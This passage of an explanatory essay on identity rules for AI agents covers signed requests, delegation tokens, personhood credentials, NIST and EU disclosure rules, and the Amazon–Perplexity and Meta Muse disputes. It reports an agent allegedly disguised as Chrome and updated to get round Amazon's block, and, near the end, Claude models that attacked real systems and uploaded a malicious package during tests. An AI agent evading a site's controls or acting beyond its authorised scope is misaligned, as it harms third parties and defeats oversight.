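The accusations don't seem to have hurt sales rank. Books with at least one accusation had a median category rank of 5.5, compared with 7 for the others. But all of them were bestsellers, so the comparison leaves out any book that suspicion had kept off the list. An unknown author with three reviews probably has more to lose from an accusation than an author with 4,000.

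Dibia suggests that platforms ignore isolated accusations and look for books where several reviewers independently cite concrete evidence. Eight of the 78 books drew at least two accusations, and four of those eight had such evidence. This is a sensible way to choose which books to examine, and it would protect the 2018 book's author from one reader's guess.

Relying on accusations from several reviewers assumes that the reviewers are independent. They can read each other's reviews, so the second person to call an author fake may be repeating the first. A rival could also post several accusations from different accounts. Amazon would have to check for coordination before relying on the accusers, but honest customers who used the same chatbot to help with their reviews might look like a single person.

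## Identity rules for AI agents

Amazon wouldn't have to guess whether several suspicious reviewers were one person if each account carried proof of who was behind it. Some researchers and companies want this kind of proof for AI agents, which can browse websites, write to strangers and buy things on behalf of a person or organization.

An identity rule could require an agent to state that it is an AI, to carry an identifier that stays the same across visits, or to prove who authorised it and for what. It could instead require people to prove that they are human.

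| Requirement | What a website learns | What it learns about the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that the agent is an AI | The visitor claims to be an agent | Nothing |
| Stable identifier | The same agent, or the same company's agent, has come back | Nothing at first, but repeated visits may build up a profile |
| Proof of authorisation | Someone approved this agent, within certain limits | A name or pseudonym, and what the principal wants done |
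| Proof of being human | A real person holds the credential | Only that the person exists, if the credential is well designed |

### Labels and signed requests

A program that requests a page from a website normally sends a user-agent string, a line of text giving the program's name and version. An AI agent can use this line to identify itself, but it can also give its name as Google Chrome, because the website has no way to check.

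A digital signature is much harder to fake. In 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing web requests. An IETF working group has since been adapting it for bots and agents under the name Web Bot Auth. The process is roughly this:

1. The company that runs an agent creates a pair of linked keys, which are very long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
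2. When the agent requests a page from a shop, the company's software uses the private key to compute a signature from parts of the request, such as the shop's address and an expiry time.
3. The shop fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if the sender didn't have the private key, or if anyone altered those parts of the request on the way.
4. The shop refuses expired signatures, so a thief who copies one can't use it for long.

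The shop then knows which company's key signed the request, and it can keep a record of how agents using that key behave. The signature doesn't identify the customer, since the company can use one key for a million customers. It also doesn't show that the agent is honest, because a fraudster can publish a key too.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, not just the model. The identifier would lead to information about the system, such as its safety certifications, and help an investigator find out whom to contact if the system malfunctioned.

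Identifiers can also harm privacy. If a woman's agent uses the same identifier with a pharmacy, a law firm and a dating site, the three could combine their records of her. A new identifier for each session would prevent this, but then the pharmacy couldn't recognise an agent that had misbehaved the week before. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted where an AI system could have a large impact, for example when it makes payments or contacts people. An agent that only looks up train times probably doesn't need one.

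### Proof of who authorised an agent

Many people give an agent the passwords to their accounts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns against this in *Back to the Future*, a post about agents and identity. If an agent logs in as its user, a shop's records can't show whether the user or the agent placed an order. NIST wants each agent to have its own credentials, tied to the user's identity.

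*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two existing protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The proposed system uses three tokens, which are pieces of signed data. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token, links the two and sets out what the agent may do.

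Ruth, for example, has advanced Parkinson's disease and can't reliably use a mouse or keyboard, so she wants an agent to buy her groceries. She signs in once, by voice, to a service that vouches for her identity, and lets the agent spend up to £80 by Friday, with delivery only to her home. The service issues a signed token that records those limits. At the checkout, the agent presents the token and the shop verifies the signature. If the agent tries to spend £95 or send the food elsewhere, the shop refuses the order. Ruth can cancel the token without changing her password.

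An ordinary token works for anyone who has it, so a thief could use Ruth's. NIST recommends protocols that also require the agent to prove it holds a matching private key, which the thief wouldn't have.

It's harder to turn a person's wishes into limits that a shop can check, especially when the wish is "something my sister would like" and not just "up to £80". South and colleagues propose translating permissions from ordinary language into precise rules that people can audit, though the translation could be wrong. Asking Ruth to approve every step would not solve this. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

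The token can carry a pseudonym instead of Ruth's name. A shop that delivers to her home will still learn her address, but a digital ticket seller might need to know only that one verified person approved the purchase. The service that vouches for her may learn much more, since it could see every shop she uses.

### Proof of being human

In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a credential that lets someone show she is a real person without revealing who she is. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that each applicant is a real person and gives her at most one credential. When a website asks for proof, her phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show she holds a valid credential without handing it over.

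The phone also produces a pseudonym for that website. She has the same pseudonym on every visit, so the website can limit her to one account or ban her. She has a different pseudonym on each website, and the websites can't use them to match her activity, even if they cooperate with each other and with the issuer.

The holder of a credential can let an agent use it, so the credential doesn't prove that a person is at the keyboard. Adler and colleagues treat this as a possible benefit. An agent could show that it acts for a verified person, and a website could then count people instead of agents without learning anyone's name.

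The most serious objection is that some people would be unable to get a credential, for example because they have no passport, smartphone or permanent address, or have good reason to avoid their government. They could avoid a few websites that ask for the credential, but if banks, shops and forums all did, they would lose access to much of ordinary life. An issuer that can refuse or cancel credentials would also have great power over its critics.

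Adler and colleagues recognise these risks and favour having several issuers, so that people don't depend on one. This weakens the limit on how many people one person can appear to be, because someone could get a credential from each issuer. With five issuers, they could pass for five people. That may be acceptable, since they still couldn't pass for 10,000.

People can also lend or sell their credentials. The Americans who helped North Korean workers pass employers' checks went to far more trouble than this would require. The privacy protection covers only the credential, so a website that also asks for a telephone number can still link its records to those of other websites.

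### NIST's plans for agents inside companies

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) sets out NIST's ideas for a proposed project to show organisations how to apply existing identity standards to agents. Besides the two protocols that South and colleagues build on, it lists standards for giving software its own cryptographic identity and for creating and cancelling accounts across many systems.

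The project would focus on agents within businesses and other organisations, such as those that manage calendars, respond to security alerts or release software. A company can give its own agents credentials and control what they can access, but a shop has no such control over an unknown agent from outside. Booth and colleagues leave "external agents from untrusted sources" for possible later work. Starting with internal agents is reasonable, but it postpones the cases in which deception is most likely.

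Booth and colleagues devote much of the paper to questions, including what information an agent's identity should include, whether the identity should last or expire with each task, and how to tie the agent's actions to a human's approval. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for a talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NIST centre in charge, the NCCoE, offers a summary of the responses on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites further comments on a rolling basis. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper had "AI".) The project was still at the planning stage in mid-November 2026.

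In its later post, NIST does discuss consumers' agents and acknowledges that a business may struggle to tell one from a human, especially if the user has shared her password. FIDO, an industry group, is working on credentials that would link agents to their users, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is just as easy.

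### The European duty to disclose

The European Union already has a law on the first of the four requirements. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI, unless this is obvious. Mondaq (2026) reports that a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

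The Act never uses the word "agent", as Conventus Law pointed out when the European Commission published draft guidelines on Article 50. The final version, the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), applies the article to agents. Providers should design an agent to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If a provider can't predict whether the agent will interact with a person, the agent should identify itself wherever an interaction is reasonably likely.

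These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The court might decide that Article 50 requires agents to disclose that they are AI but not whom they work for. Disclosing whom they work for is also more intrusive. If Ruth's agent had to give her full name, a pharmacist could learn who was asking about a medicine before Ruth had decided to buy it.

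The duty falls on the company that provides the agent, so Ruth wouldn't break Article 50 if her agent failed to identify itself while doing her private shopping. This seems right, because she probably couldn't change how it introduces itself.

Article 50 protects people, however, and much online shopping involves no person on the seller's side. The guidelines exclude exchanges between AI systems that aren't meant to reach a human, and virtual environments without direct human contact. An agent that writes to a shop's staff about a refund has to identify itself, but one that only clicks through an automated checkout probably doesn't, even if it is one of 10,000 working for the same reseller.

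### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity and Meta

Amazon has gone to court over an agent that didn't identify itself. The assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop for her. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of its website, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that followed both rules could browse products but couldn't buy them through a customer's account.

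Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon later sent a letter demanding that Perplexity "stop disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser" and identify its agents. The IAPP article *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* interprets this demand to mean that Amazon would have accepted an agent that identified itself and followed the terms. But those terms would still have kept the agent out of customers' accounts.

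The two companies also describe the conduct differently. Amazon alleges that after it put up a technical barrier, Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get round it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports that Perplexity argued its agent acts no differently from a person using a browser. If so, Perplexity has a point that the shop loses little by not knowing that the shopper is an agent. But a program that holds a customer's login details may create security risks that the customer's own browsing doesn't.

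Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' accounts. The court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers', according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

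On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the order. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the judges reasoned that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers and that Perplexity's assistant was her tool. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

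This ruling doesn't give agents a right to remain anonymous. The judges limited it to the meaning of "access" in the two hacking laws, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, and that it had also begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. Muse's users were shown a notice that an unauthorised agent had broken terms they had agreed to.

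Amazon says Muse fails to identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. A label would help Amazon exclude agents, whether to protect customers' accounts or to control what customers see.

Amazon blocked Muse even though, by Amazon's account, the agent didn't identify itself, so Amazon must have recognised it some other way. Nobody appears to have published how often such methods mistake a person for an agent. People who use voice control or other assistive software could be at particular risk because they may move through a page in unusual ways. This risk is inferred from how text detectors once treated unusual writers, and a shop could test for it by asking disabled customers to try its website.

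### One shopper and 10,000 agents

Ruth now wants a concert ticket. There are 5,000 tickets, and 20,000 fans want one each. Ruth and 199 other fans can't manage the website on their own, so they use agents that truthfully identify themselves. A reseller runs 10,000 agents disguised as ordinary browsers, each of which asks for one ticket. The seller allocates the tickets at random among all the requests it accepts.

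| Seller's rule | Expected tickets for the 200 fans with agents | Expected tickets for the reseller |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33 | 1,667 |
| Block agents that identify themselves | 0 | 1,678 |
| One ticket per agent | 33 | 1,667 |
| One ticket per principal | 50 | Less than 1 |
| One ticket per principal, but the reseller borrows 500 identities | 49 | 122 |

Blocking labelled agents shuts Ruth out and slightly helps the reseller, who has fewer fans to compete with. It penalizes agents for identifying themselves, much as people are penalized for disclosing AI use. The experiments on that penalty concern trust in people, so extending it to agents is partly an inference. Amazon's terms are more direct evidence, because they bar identified agents from doing something the customer could do herself.

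Limiting each agent to one ticket changes nothing, because the reseller already has as many agents as he needs. Limiting the number of tickets per signing key could be worse. If all 200 fans used agents from one company that share a key, and the seller allowed ten tickets per key, the fans would get at most ten tickets between them, while the reseller could create more keys.

A limit works here only if it applies to the principal. The seller would need delegation tokens or site-specific pseudonyms to count the people behind the agents, but not their names. It also wouldn't need to know which buyers were using AI, so it could drop the label. The reseller could still borrow identities, but even with 500 he would get 93 per cent fewer tickets than with no rule.

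These numbers are invented, and there seems to be no published trial of such a rule with real agents. The case for the rule rests on arithmetic and on an inference from caps on people, such as arXiv's. A reseller with enough willing accomplices could get around the rule.

A limit on principals could also catch some honest people. A carer who buys tickets for eight residents of a care home looks like a small reseller. If each resident authorises the carer, and she authorises the agent, the tokens can show that the order comes from eight people. Some residents may be unable to authorise her, so the seller would need another procedure for them. A reseller can also set up many companies cheaply, so the seller would have to count the people who control them.

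Looking for coordination would be less reliable than counting principals. Agents working for unrelated fans could seem coordinated, especially when they all send requests the moment sales open. A reseller can also make its requests look like those of many buyers. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case about software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets. Its maker relayed the brokers' requests through many internet addresses to make them harder to block.

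Asking about intent would not help the seller. A token could include the words "for personal use", but the reseller could include them too. Ruth might intend to go to the concert, then fall ill and sell her ticket. A limit of one ticket applies to both Ruth and the reseller without anyone having to judge their motives.

Sellers should also publish their limits before sales open, in a form that agents can read. Prior agreement made ICML's penalties easier to defend, but applying this to shoppers is an inference. Shoppers rarely read the terms they accept and may not know what their agents have accepted for them.

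### Harm that no principal intended

According to Stockopedia, one of the judges at the hearing in Amazon's case asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Courts can often avoid this question by looking at the principal's intent. That works for the reseller, whose agents do what he wants, but not when an agent causes harm that its principal never wanted.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four such cases, in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

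Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, and nobody running the tests meant to harm the owners of those systems. The people involved would not have broken a rule that punished only harmful intent. The models were trying to complete the attack they had been set, but they had been told that the target wasn't real. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

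The other tests don't fit these incidents much better. A single agent can break into a system, so a limit on scale or a ban on coordination may never apply, and an agent can announce that it is an AI and still do the damage.

If every connection from the test had carried an identifier, the owner of an affected system could have found out more quickly afterwards whose model it was and whom to call, which is one of the uses Chan and colleagues propose. But an agent that is breaking into a system can't be relied on to sign its requests. The operator's network would have to add the identifier to everything the agent sends, in a way the agent couldn't remove, and someone who misconfigures a test might also misconfigure that.

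Delegation tokens would probably not have prevented the break-ins either. A token can limit an agent only where a system checks the token, and an agent that exploits a security flaw may bypass that check. A barrier on the testers' side that let the models reach only the intended targets would have been more useful.

Knowing who ran an agent doesn't excuse what it did. The victim of a break-in has the same damage to repair whether the operator was malicious or careless. It therefore seems fairer to judge operators by the precautions they took, such as checking that a test was really cut off from the internet, and to consider intent only when deciding how severe the penalty should be. The law already treats many human accidents this way, though applying this approach to agents is again an inference.

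Ruth's case differs from Anthropic's because she has little control over how her agent works. The Ninth Circuit treated the agent as the user's tool, but it expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions under other laws. If Ruth approves £80 of groceries and her agent spends £800, the token would show that she didn't authorise the other £720. That would be good evidence that she shouldn't bear the loss, though it wouldn't settle whether the shop or the agent's provider should.
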